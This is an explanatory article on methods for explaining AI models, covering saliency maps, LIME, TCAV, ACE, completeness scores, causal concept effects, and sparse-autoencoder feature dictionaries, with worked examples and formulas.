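# What better methods for explaining AI models should offer: human concepts, lay accessibility, local and global scope, and measurement

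## What explanation methods do, and what was asked of better ones

An explanation method is a procedure that produces a human-readable account of why a machine-learning model gives its outputs. Research on such methods is called explainable AI (XAI) or interpretability. Most of it now concerns neural networks, but it began earlier, with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. These programs reasoned from hand-written rules, and some could explain their conclusions. A doctor using the medical program MYCIN, for example, could ask why it had not reached a different conclusion. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, describes about two decades of little research after expert systems lost favour. Work picked up in the mid-2010s because people who relied on neural networks could not defend the results, and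 the developers often did not understand them either.

Much of the new work tried to explain image classifiers, often by scoring pixels. Been Kim, a research scientist at Google Brain, had helped develop one of these pixel methods before she and her colleagues set out what a better method should offer. Over the following years, she and others asked, roughly, for explanations that use concepts people already have, make sense without training in machine learning, cover a whole class of cases as well as a single one, and come with numbers that someone can check.

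### What a saliency map shows

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, the colour values of its pixels, and outputs a score for each class it can recognise, such as "zebra" or "cash machine". Between input and output, a series of layers each compute a new list of numbers from the one before. These inner numbers are the network's activations for that picture. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the multipliers used in these calculations, until the right class usually gets the top score, and the weights then stay fixed.

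Anyone who has the model can print every activation. In Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, Kim recalled that the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun considers such models highly interpretable for that reason. She replied that people describe a dog by mentioning its puffy hair, not by listing colour values.

The saliency map was a popular attempt to turn the numbers into something a person can look at: a picture that marks how much each pixel of an input mattered to the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, write $h_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$ on picture $x$. The map then shows, for the pixel at each position $(a,b)$, the derivative

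$$\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}}$$

The tutorial *Interpretability* (Kim, 2021) explains saliency maps in terms of how much a model's prediction would change if each pixel were changed slightly, one at a time. Saliency maps are one kind of feature attribution, the general name for methods that score each input feature by its contribution to an output.

"Mattered" is ambiguous here. A derivative measures how sensitive the score is at one input, and Kim's tutorial points out that a feature can separate two classes and still have a derivative of zero if the score has levelled off at that input. A reader who assumes a dark pixel is irrelevant may therefore be wrong even when the software has computed the derivative correctly.

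Even when a saliency map picks out the right pixels, it doesn't show which concepts influenced the classification. Kim's slides *Interpretability beyond feature attribution* show a photograph that a classifier correctly labelled "cash machine", next to a misclassification, "sliding door". The saliency map shows which parts of the photograph the score is sensitive to. Kim wanted to know whether the "human" concept, the glasses or the paper had mattered, and which had mattered more. Comparing the number of marked pixels on the machine and on the person wouldn't settle this kind of question, because a large object can collect more marked pixels than a small one without having had more influence. A more basic problem is that the network's inputs were pixels, not concepts, so one can't take the derivative of the score with respect to "human" or "paper".

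Kim's last question about the photograph was whether the answer holds for all other cash-machine predictions. A saliency map covers only one picture, so to reach a conclusion about cash machines in general, somebody has to go through the maps one at a time and form an impression. Kim and colleagues describe two cat photographs, with the ears brighter in one map than in the other, and ask how anyone could tell from these maps how important ears are to the class "cat".

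### Kinds of explanation, and what makes one faithful

A saliency map is a post hoc explanation, which means it is computed for a model that has already been trained, without changing the model. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, where the explanation is part of the model's own computation. The usual example is a short list of if-then rules. The rules a person reads are the ones that produce the answer, so nobody has to approximate what the model does. But a model designed this way can still be hard to follow. In a 2021 tutorial, Kim shows a decision tree that has grown to about twenty nodes and asks the audience what its overall logic was.

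Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output for one input, while a global explanation is meant to hold for a whole class of inputs or for the whole model. Neither can replace the other. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, note that a feature that is important globally may be unimportant in a particular case, and vice versa. Mueller and colleagues add that users learn little about how a system works generally from a justification of one decision, whereas a general account may help them understand individual decisions.

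Faithfulness, also called fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Writers disagree about whether a faithful explanation must also be complete. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) counts an explanation as faithful only if it is both correct and complete, with enough information to compute the output from the input. Almost any explanation short enough to read fails that standard. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) treats completeness separately, so leaving out secondary factors makes an explanation less complete but no less faithful, provided that what remains is true of the model. Any explanation of a large network will be a summary, and the looser definition is more useful for judging summaries.

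An unfaithful explanation can still be very convincing. Mueller and colleagues give the example of telling users that a system is based on the advice of the country's best physicians, which may well persuade them without explaining how the system reached its answer. Kim's group found a similar problem with saliency maps. They showed the maps to 50 online workers and asked whether a model had relied more on the image or on the caption printed in it. The workers were right 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance, and were very confident even when wrong.

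### The wishes and where they come from

Kim and colleagues describe the difficulty geometrically. A model's state is a point in a vector space $E_m$, whose axes are things like pixel values and activations. People work in another space, $E_h$, whose axes are concepts, meaning properties such as "striped" for which people have a word or examples. An interpretation is a function $g$ from $E_m$ to $E_h$. They accept that $g$ may fail for parts of $E_m$ and will never cover every concept a person might have.

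Their candidate for $g$ is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activations, called the concept activation vector (CAV). The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly along that direction. They list four goals for the method.

Accessibility means the user needs little or no expertise in machine learning. Customization means the user can ask about any concept, including one that nobody considered when training the model. In some experiments, the group defined a concept with about 30 pictures from a search engine. Plug-in readiness means the method works without retraining or modifying the model. Global quantification means a single number can describe a whole class or set of examples.

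The four goals address different concerns. Customization and global quantification answer the complaints about the cat's ears and the cash machine. Plug-in readiness is a practical argument against replacing a model with one that is interpretable by design, and saliency maps already meet this goal because they need no retraining either. Kim told Quanta Magazine that important models were already in use everywhere, many of them at Google, and she wished good luck to anyone proposing to rebuild them.

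Kim later gave accessibility more weight. In the abstract of her talk *Interpretability for Everyone*, she complains that most recent methods were "designed by machine learning experts, for machine learning experts", and calls for methods that help lay people, who may have other expertise, such as in medicine. A lay user here is anyone without machine-learning training, including both an eye specialist checking a diagnostic model and the patient. Their needs probably differ, because the specialist has a list of concepts that ought to matter and wants to test them, while the patient may have no such list.

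The wish for local explanations in terms of concepts came last. In the backup slides of her 2021 tutorial, Kim concedes that the concept methods she has just presented "are all global explanations only", and contrasts "All the zebras" with "My zebras!". A concept can score high for a whole class yet have no effect on the prediction for the one picture a user cares about. She marks work on this as ongoing and describes an attempt to combine TCAV with an existing feature-attribution method.

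### Two earlier lists

People had drawn up such lists before, and the oldest relevant ones concern expert systems. Early explanation programs mostly restated the rules that had fired. In 1988, Johanna Moore and William Swartout of the Explainable Expert Systems project criticized this as the recap-as-explanation myth, because the text could be true and still be incomprehensible or irrelevant to the user. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991), from the same project, lists nine requirements. Fidelity comes first, and most of the others concern conversation, such as answering follow-up questions and taking account of what the user knows. One of the project's programs, which advised programmers on style, added a definition when its record of a user showed that a term would be new to them.

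Ribeiro and colleagues wrote their list of "desired characteristics" to introduce LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple model to the results. For a diagnosis of flu the outcome might be that "sneeze" and "headache" counted for it and "no fatigue" against. Two of their wishes appear directly in the sum that LIME makes as small as it can when it explains an input $x$:

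$$\min_{g \in G}\; \big[\, \Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) \,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, and $g$ is a candidate explanation from a family $G$ of simple models. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on inputs close to $x$, where $\pi_x$ defines "close", and $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is. The method balances local faithfulness against simplicity.

| | Moore and Paris | Ribeiro and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
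|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Text comes from the same knowledge the system reasons with | Explanation matches the model near the input | Not among the four goals |
| Terms | Natural language, organised as people organise it | A few understandable components, which may differ from the model's features | Any concept the user can define by examples |
| Reader | Fitted to the user's knowledge and goals; follow-up questions allowed | Depends on the audience | Little or no machine-learning expertise |
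| Systems covered | Expert systems built in one framework | Any model, treated as a black box | A trained model, left unchanged |
| Scope | Answers, strategies and definitions, over a whole dialogue | One prediction, plus a representative selection | A whole class in one number |

Moore and Paris could require fidelity (first row) and build it in, because an expert system's knowledge was already written in statements that a program could turn into sentences. A trained network contains no such statements. Kim and colleagues discuss fidelity as a challenge for every post hoc method, and they test whether a concept's score differs from that of random pictures, but fidelity is not one of their stated goals. Neither of the later lists includes conversation, which would let users follow up on an explanation they did not understand. Mueller and colleagues predicted that neural network researchers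 would have to relearn many of the lessons of the 1980s, and the need for conversation looks like one of them.

Lists of this sort have kept appearing. Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026), in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, find them fragmented and often ambiguous, and object that they present desired properties as equals when some depend on others. They argue that trust and accountability depend on more basic properties such as faithfulness. The same reasoning applies to accessibility, because if an explanation misdescribes the model, making it easier to read only spreads the error to more people.

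### Two meanings of "quantitative"

The word "quantitative" has two meanings in these lists. One is that the explanation is itself a number. In Kim's slides, the concept "stripes" gets a TCAV score of 0.9 for the class "zebra", which means that for 90% of the zebra pictures, a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score counts only the direction of each change, so the rises could all be tiny, and 0.9 does not mean that stripes make up 90% of the reason. Saliency maps are also quantitative in this sense, because they give a number for each pixel.

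A number can also be used to grade an explanation. LIME supplies both kinds of number. The weight on "sneeze" is part of the explanation, while the value of $\mathcal{L}$ indicates how poorly the explanation imitates the model. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of the explanation's faithfulness. When Kim and colleagues ask for "global quantification," they are asking for an explanation in the form of a number, which can be precise and still be wrong about the model.

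Researchers disagree about which of these demands should come first. Kim and others who work with concepts want explanations in the user's own terms, for models that are already in use. Researchers in what Kim calls "interpretability for science" study the network itself, starting from the features it has learned, whether or not people have names for them. Others care less about an explanation's form than about whether it helps people do a task better.

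## The case for explaining models in the user's own concepts

An eye doctor grading a retinal photograph looks for particular lesions. If a model grades the same photograph and its explanation is a map of highlighted pixels, she has to work out which lesions they correspond to before she can agree or disagree. Supporters of concept-based explanation want the method to do this translation by turning the model's activations into concepts. Researchers can then test the translation, which they can't do when each reader makes it privately.

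Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) argue in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that people group similar examples together and think in terms of those groups, so explanations should use them too. This fits Kim's view of the purpose of interpretability. In her 2021 tutorial, she argues that people need to understand only enough about a model for the task at hand, and that helping them distrust a model is often more important than helping them trust it.

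Explaining a model in the user's own concepts works only if the network contains something that corresponds to those concepts. Kim and colleagues relied on earlier findings that simple linear classifiers could pick out meaningful directions in a network's activations. They assumed that a concept such as "striped" corresponds to a direction, so one can measure how the class score changes when the activations move that way. The approach depends on this assumption, and researchers have since found cases where the direction doesn't represent the concept the user intended. Most of the work described here dates from 2017 to 2021 and concerns the image classifiers of those years.

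### From a set of pictures to a score

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score. She collects a set $P_C$ of pictures that show the concept $C$, in this case stripes, and a set $N$ of random pictures. She also chooses a layer $l$ of the network, where each picture $x$ produces a list of $m$ activations, $f_l(x)$.

She then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the activations of the striped pictures from those of the random ones. If the layer had only two neurons, each picture would be a point on a plane, and the classifier would separate the two groups with a straight line. With thousands of neurons, the boundary is a hyperplane. The concept activation vector $v_C^l$ is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side.

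The next step resembles a saliency map, with the concept in place of the pixel. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, the function that turns the activations at layer $l$ into a score for class $k$. The sensitivity of that score to the concept, for picture $x$, is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l$$

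The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast the score rises as each activation increases, and its dot product with the CAV gives the rate of rise in the concept's direction. The analyst changes only the activations, not the picture, and there may be no real picture that would produce the new activations.

The TCAV score then summarises the set $X_k$ of all pictures with label $k$:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

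Take an invented layer with two neurons, a "striped" CAV of $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and five zebra pictures.

| Picture | Gradient | Dot product with the CAV | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.3 − 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | (0, 0.5) | 0 + 0.4 | 0.4 |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Picture 2, at 0.1, counts as much as picture 4, at 2.0, although the zebra score rises twenty times as fast for picture 4. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the score could use the derivatives' sizes as well as their signs, but they like the fraction because it is easy to interpret for a whole class. A reader who sees only the 0.8 won't know that picture 3 had a negative derivative, or what kind of zebra picture it was.

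A linear classifier will find some boundary between almost any two sets of pictures, so even a "concept" made of random pictures yields a CAV and a score. To guard against this, the analyst trains the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a different set of random pictures. She then runs a two-sided t-test on the scores. The null hypothesis is a score of 0.5, meaning that a step along the CAV raises the class score for half of the pictures. If she can't reject it, she discards the result. Kim and colleagues also halve the significance threshold to correct for making two comparisons.

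At one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, the test removed "dotted", which had wrongly scored high for zebras. In the results that passed, "striped" always ranked as the most important texture. But only the random pictures change between runs, so the test offers little protection against a badly chosen set of striped pictures. With 500 runs, an average score only slightly above 0.5 can also be statistically significant, so a concept can pass with a stable score but little influence. Kim and colleagues nonetheless promise in their slides a measure of a concept's importance "if and only if your network learned about it".

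CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to point in similar directions. To distinguish such concepts, the analyst can train the classifier on one concept's pictures against the other's, instead of against random pictures, to get a relative CAV. For zebras, the group used striped pictures against dotted and meshed ones. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar note that relative scores are most useful for finding which of several concepts is most relevant, and less useful for finding whether a concept is relevant at all.

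### Trying TCAV on real and rigged networks

Kim and colleagues first checked whether CAVs matched the concepts they were meant to represent. They sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes. They then tested which concepts mattered to two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Red mattered for fire engines and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. "Female" was highly relevant to "apron", and one racial category to ping-pong balls, although the networks' training labels did not include gender or race. For "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept were enough to show that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier work, in which an image generated to excite a dumbbell neuron as much as possible included an arm.

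These results are believable, but their agreement with expectations is weak evidence because nobody knew for certain what the two networks relied on. The group therefore made a dataset that would let them find out, with three classes (zebra, cab and cucumber) and a caption written at the bottom of each picture. The caption always named the right class at a noise level of zero, while at 30% each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word such as "rabbit" instead. They trained four networks, each with a different level of noise.

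A network trained on these pictures could learn to use the object, the caption or both. To see which, the group measured its accuracy on pictures without captions, reasoning that accuracy would stay high only if the network had learned to use the object. They compared this accuracy with TCAV scores for an "image" concept and a "caption" concept. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object, and the image concept scored high. For cucumbers, the networks' accuracy without captions rose with the level of noise, and so did their TCAV scores for the image concept.

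Kim and colleagues call this an "approximated" ground truth. The qualification is needed because a network's accuracy without captions doesn't show how much the captions counted when they were present.

The 50 online workers who barely beat chance with saliency maps judged two of these four networks, the ones trained with 0% and 100% noise. Each worker did six tasks on one network, covering the three classes with two kinds of saliency map. In each task, the worker saw four pictures with their maps, rated the importance of the image and of the caption on 10-point scales, and then rated their confidence on a 5-point scale. In more than half of the conditions, the image and caption ratings either did not differ significantly or favoured the wrong concept. Workers were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. Whenever one kind of map led them to the right answer, the other kind did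 not.

This is good evidence that people misread saliency maps, but not that they read TCAV scores better, because none of the workers saw any scores. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar write in their review that users were almost always right when they had TCAV scores, but Kim and colleagues reported no such test in the original paper. They compared the scores themselves with the judgments of people who were looking at saliency maps.

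The experiment closest to real use concerned diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that can cause blindness. The model graded photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). For level 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors associate with that level and low for a sign that they don't. For level 1, the mild form, the scores were high for microaneurysms, which belong to that level, but also for a type of lesion abbreviated HMA, which is more typical of level 2. The model also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to put less emphasis on HMA at level 1.

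Her comment is probably the best argument for the approach. She found a plausible reason for a known error and proposed a correction, using the vocabulary of her own job. But she was one doctor, and Kim and colleagues did not report changing the model to test her correction.

Other researchers later used the method in fields where experts already shared a set of concepts. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar list several of these concepts, including the texture of cell nuclei for a model that detects tumour tissue and the eye of the storm for one that recognises Category 4 cyclones.

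### When the user has no concept to test

A user of TCAV learns only about the concepts she thinks of testing. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) objected that the possible concepts are unlimited and that people may pick the wrong ones. They wanted a method that finds concepts automatically, and they set three conditions for the results. Each example of a concept should be meaningful on its own. Examples of one concept should look alike and differ from examples of other concepts. The concept should also be necessary for predicting the class correctly.

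Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE) starts with 50 pictures of one class. The software cuts each picture into segments at three scales (15, 50 and 80 pieces) to catch whole objects, parts of objects and textures. It enlarges each segment to the size the network expects and records the activations. A clustering algorithm then sorts the segments into 25 groups with similar activations, and the software keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each group. It drops groups that come from only one or a few pictures. Each remaining group is a concept, which TCAV then scores.

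Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 of the 1,000 classes that Inception V3 had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For police vans, the important concepts included the tyres and the police logo, but not the asphalt. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. The researchers checked 50 training pictures of basketball and found jerseys in 48. A user who had to supply her own concepts would probably have tested the ball, but might never have thought of jerseys.

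To test whether the groups made sense to people, the researchers showed 30 participants sets of six images and asked which one didn't belong. Participants found the intruder 99% of the time in ACE's concepts and 97% of the time in concepts from a dataset that people had labelled by hand. In a second, harder test, participants chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class. They picked the real concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word, and on average 55 or 56% used the most common word or a synonym (the paper gives both figures). For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

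People can see that some segments belong together without agreeing on what they are. This is a problem for a method meant to communicate in human concepts, because one user may conclude that the network responds to faces and another that it responds to people.

The researchers also tested whether the concepts mattered to the network, using 1,000 new pictures. The five most important concepts alone were "enough to reach within 80% of the original accuracy". Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had previously classified correctly. In another experiment, they pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. A random guess among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. The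 concepts ACE finds evidently have a strong effect on the network's classifications. The result also means that the network can often recognise a class when its parts are in the wrong places, which a list of concepts would not have shown the user.

ACE has its own weaknesses, several of which Ghorbani and colleagues point out. It can return near-duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea. It finds only concepts that consist of a patch of pixels, so it misses anything more abstract. It also measures similarity with a network's activations, so segments that the network represents similarly may look unrelated to a person.

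### Whether the concepts are enough

Ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores even if the list omits the concept that decides most cases. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to measure how much is missing. They measure how much of the model's accuracy remains when we keep only how strongly the activations point along each of $m$ concept directions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and discard everything else.

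Write $v_c(x)$ for the concept values that remain for input $x$. A small extra network $g$ learns to rebuild the activations from these values, and the original network's later layers $h$ turn the result into a prediction. If $f$ is the whole original model, $y$ the true label and $a_r$ the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness score is

$$\eta_f(c_1, \dots, c_m) = \frac{\sup_g P\big[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\,\big] - a_r}{P\big[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\,\big] - a_r}$$

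A score of 1 means the concepts preserve all the model's accuracy, and 0 means they do no better than guessing. For a model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, the four concepts alone give an accuracy of $0.5 + 0.97 \times 0.4$, or about 89%.

They also give an example that TCAV can miss altogether. Suppose a model outputs 1 when an odd number of $m$ on-off features are on. Someone who knows all the features but one can do no better than chance at predicting the output, so those $m-1$ concepts have a completeness of 0, while the full set has a completeness of 1. TCAV measures the slope of the output in one direction at a time. Switching a feature on raises the output in half of the cases and lowers it in the other half, so counting rises and falls would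 make every feature look irrelevant.

To divide the credit among concepts, Yeh and colleagues borrow the Shapley value from game theory. The importance of concept $c_i$ is the average rise in completeness when it joins the other concepts, taken over every subset $S$ that it could join:

$$s_i(\eta) = \sum_{S \subseteq C_S \setminus c_i} \frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

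Here $C_S$ is the full set of $m$ concepts. With two features in the odd-number model, the first one added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each gets ½. Yeh and colleagues call this measure ConceptSHAP. It depends on how much accuracy the concept contributes, whereas a TCAV score does not.

The same group also searched for concepts that make the completeness score as high as possible, while keeping the examples of each concept similar and the concepts distinct. On artificial images with up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels, people who looked at the examples could identify all five, compared with three for ACE's concepts, though each method had only eight judges. Adding phrases typical of a concept full of words like "worst" and "awful" to the end of each film review lowered the model's average score from 0.516 to 0.103, and adding phrases from one with words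 like "excellent" raised it to 0.678. This is better evidence than the completeness score alone that the model responds to these concepts.

A high completeness score doesn't guarantee that the concepts are meaningful or that the reconstruction matches the model. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar point out that even a random direction in the activations carries some predictive information. With enough such directions and a flexible $g$, a set of meaningless concepts could presumably score well. The formula also compares accuracies on the true labels, so a reconstruction could score 1 even if it makes mistakes on different inputs from the model. Completeness is better at detecting failure, since a low score means that the user's concepts are not enough. Yeh and colleagues add that a high score for concepts that make no sense to people may mean that the network bases its decisions on something hard to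 explain. Researchers were still working on completeness in September 2026, when *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) appeared.

### Whether the concept changes the prediction

A different gap concerns correlation. Bicycles and cars often appear in the same street photographs, and a method may therefore report that cars matter to the class "bicycle", even if removing the cars would change nothing. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept by this kind of change. For a classifier $f$, an image $I$ and a concept $C_0$ that is either present (1) or absent (0),

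$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)\big]$$

The $do$ means someone sets the concept and leaves everything else unchanged, instead of choosing images where the concept happens to be present. The letter $g$ now stands for the process that produces the images.

The researchers tested the idea on a network that classified pictures of a single coloured bar as horizontal or vertical. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green, but with enough training data the network learned to ignore colour. Switching a bar's colour didn't change the prediction, so the causal effect of colour was 0, yet its TCAV score was 1.0. One likely reason is that most of the green bars were also vertical, so a boundary between green and red pictures ran close to the boundary between vertical and horizontal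 ones. The CAV for "green" would then point partly towards "vertical".

That is a serious problem for the "if and only if" in the slides. A t-test wouldn't help, because a stable correlation gives a stable score. In a milder dataset, with 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones in red, the causal effect was again 0 and the TCAV score was 0.76. With a 99% to 1% split, the network did depend on colour, with an effect of 0.58, and the TCAV score was 1.00. TCAV therefore gave high scores whether or not the network used colour. The difference between 0.58 and 1.00 doesn't measure TCAV's error, because the two measures have different scales. TCAV counts signs, and its neutral point is 0.5.

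Bars are easy to recolour, but nobody can remove every car from a collection of street photographs without changing anything else. For such cases, Goyal and colleagues train an image generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, on the classifier's training data. It produces pairs of images that are meant to differ only in the concept, and the average change in the classifier's output across these pairs is the estimate of the concept's effect. They tested the method on photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in, so they knew the true effect. In the most biased dataset, the true effect was 0.694 and the estimate was 0.651.

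The generator can learn the same correlations as any other model, and may add a car when asked for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues admit this and suggest two checks, one with a concept that must have a large effect and one with a concept that should have none. Failing either check suggests a problem, but passing both does not prove that the generator is sound. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay fixed, which is impossible when two concepts exclude each other.

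Kim, who co-wrote the paper, did not insist in her 2021 tutorial that explanations be causal. She argued that causal methods often assume there are no hidden common causes, and that for high-stakes uses she would "rather have useful, well-validated explanation than nothing at all". This is reasonable as long as the validation includes cases like the coloured bars, because the caption experiment alone would have made TCAV look safer than it is.

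### How the methods meet the four goals

The later methods fill gaps in TCAV, but each gives up some of what made it convenient.

| | TCAV | ACE | Completeness | Causal concept effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | User collects example pictures | No examples needed, but the user has to interpret the groups | User interprets examples of each concept | Someone has to train an image generator |
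| Customization | Any concept the user can illustrate | The software chooses the concepts | The user's concepts or discovered ones | Concepts with labels in the data, or ones a person can edit in |
| Plug-in readiness | Model unchanged; needs its activations and gradients | Same as TCAV | Model unchanged; needs an extra small network | Model unchanged; needs only its outputs |
| Global quantification | Share of a class's pictures with a rise | Same as TCAV, for each discovered concept | Share of accuracy that a set of concepts preserves | Average change in the model's output |

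Plug-in readiness is the easiest claim to accept, since none of the methods retrains the classifier. The claim that a single number can explain a class needs qualifying, because TCAV gives one number per layer and someone has to decide which layer to report. In tests by Kim and colleagues, texture influenced the "zebra" score in earlier layers, while the signal for race in the ping-pong class grew stronger towards the output.

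Accessibility has the least evidence. Anyone can collect 30 pictures, but choosing a layer and interpreting a significance test take expertise. The main evidence from an actual user is one doctor's comment, and that doctor's profession had already named the things worth looking for. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar ask why people can understand some directions in a network and not others, and whether people could learn new concepts from a model that outperforms them. If such a model relies on something that nobody has yet named or collected examples of, the user can't test for it with TCAV.

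## The case for starting from the model's own features

Suppose someone used TCAV to find out how a language model adds 36 and 59. She would have to guess which concepts matter and collect examples of each, and would probably start with the steps taught at school, such as carrying the one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), of the AI company Anthropic, traced this sum through the model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a different method. One part of the network computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, while another estimated the total at around 92. Combining the two results gave 95. A TCAV user would probably not have thought to collect examples of "around 92".

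Cases like this are the best argument for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what a network computes. A user who brings her own concepts can only confirm or reject what she already suspected. Researchers in this field prefer to find the units that the model computes with and name them afterwards. ACE took a step in this direction by grouping image patches without predefined concepts, but it covered one class of images at a time. The newer methods look for units across all of a model's inputs.

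In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare their tools to a microscope and argue that the discoveries a tool makes possible are the best measure of its value. The comparison makes it easier to accept results that only specialists can read at first, since biologists didn't expect patients to look at their own cells.

### Learning a dictionary of features

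A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. As in an image classifier, each layer computes a list of activations. Each entry in the list is a neuron, the obvious unit to study, but most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

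A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Let $a$ be the list of $D$ activations that a layer computes for one token. The SAE's encoder turns it into a list $z$ of $M$ feature values, where $M$ is usually much larger than $D$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $a$ from $z$:

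$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make the reconstruction loss, $\|\hat{a} - a\|_2^2$, as small as possible. An older version has no TopK step and discourages large values of $z$ with a penalty:

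$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat{a} - a\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The larger $\lambda$ is, the more entries of $z$ end up at zero.

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the layer's activations, and these columns form the dictionary. A feature's direction resembles a CAV, but nobody had to supply examples of a concept to find it. In an invented example, a layer has two neurons and a dictionary of three directions, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. When the activations are $(1.2,\ 1.7)$, both neurons are active, but the third feature alone, with a value of 2, reconstructs them as $(1.2,\ 1.6)$, with a loss of 0.01.

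*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason to expect features found this way to mean something to people. A large collection of text covers many concepts, while any one sentence contains very few, so a description that uses few features at a time may pick out concepts. This expectation is reasonable and often correct. For example, one feature listed in the paper responds to mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish. But the loss only rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, with no term for whether a person could understand a feature or whether the model's later layers use it.

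### Naming the features

Training gives each feature a direction but no name, and a dictionary can contain millions of features, so researchers usually have another language model write the labels. They collect texts on which a feature has a high value and texts on which it has a low value, then ask that language model what the high-value texts have in common. For an SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress, this method produced labels such as "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress" and "A person named Katie or Kathryn".

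*Discover-then-Name* (2024) describes a method for CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space. The method finds features with an SAE, then uses CLIP's representations of the words in a large vocabulary to choose a name for each feature. A simpler classifier then makes predictions from the named features. The classifier is therefore interpretable by design, although nobody had to list its concepts in advance.

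A label implies a prediction about when the feature will be active, so researchers can test it. In a 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, describe a common procedure in which a language model reads the label and some new passages, then estimates how strongly the feature responds to each passage. The label's score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values.

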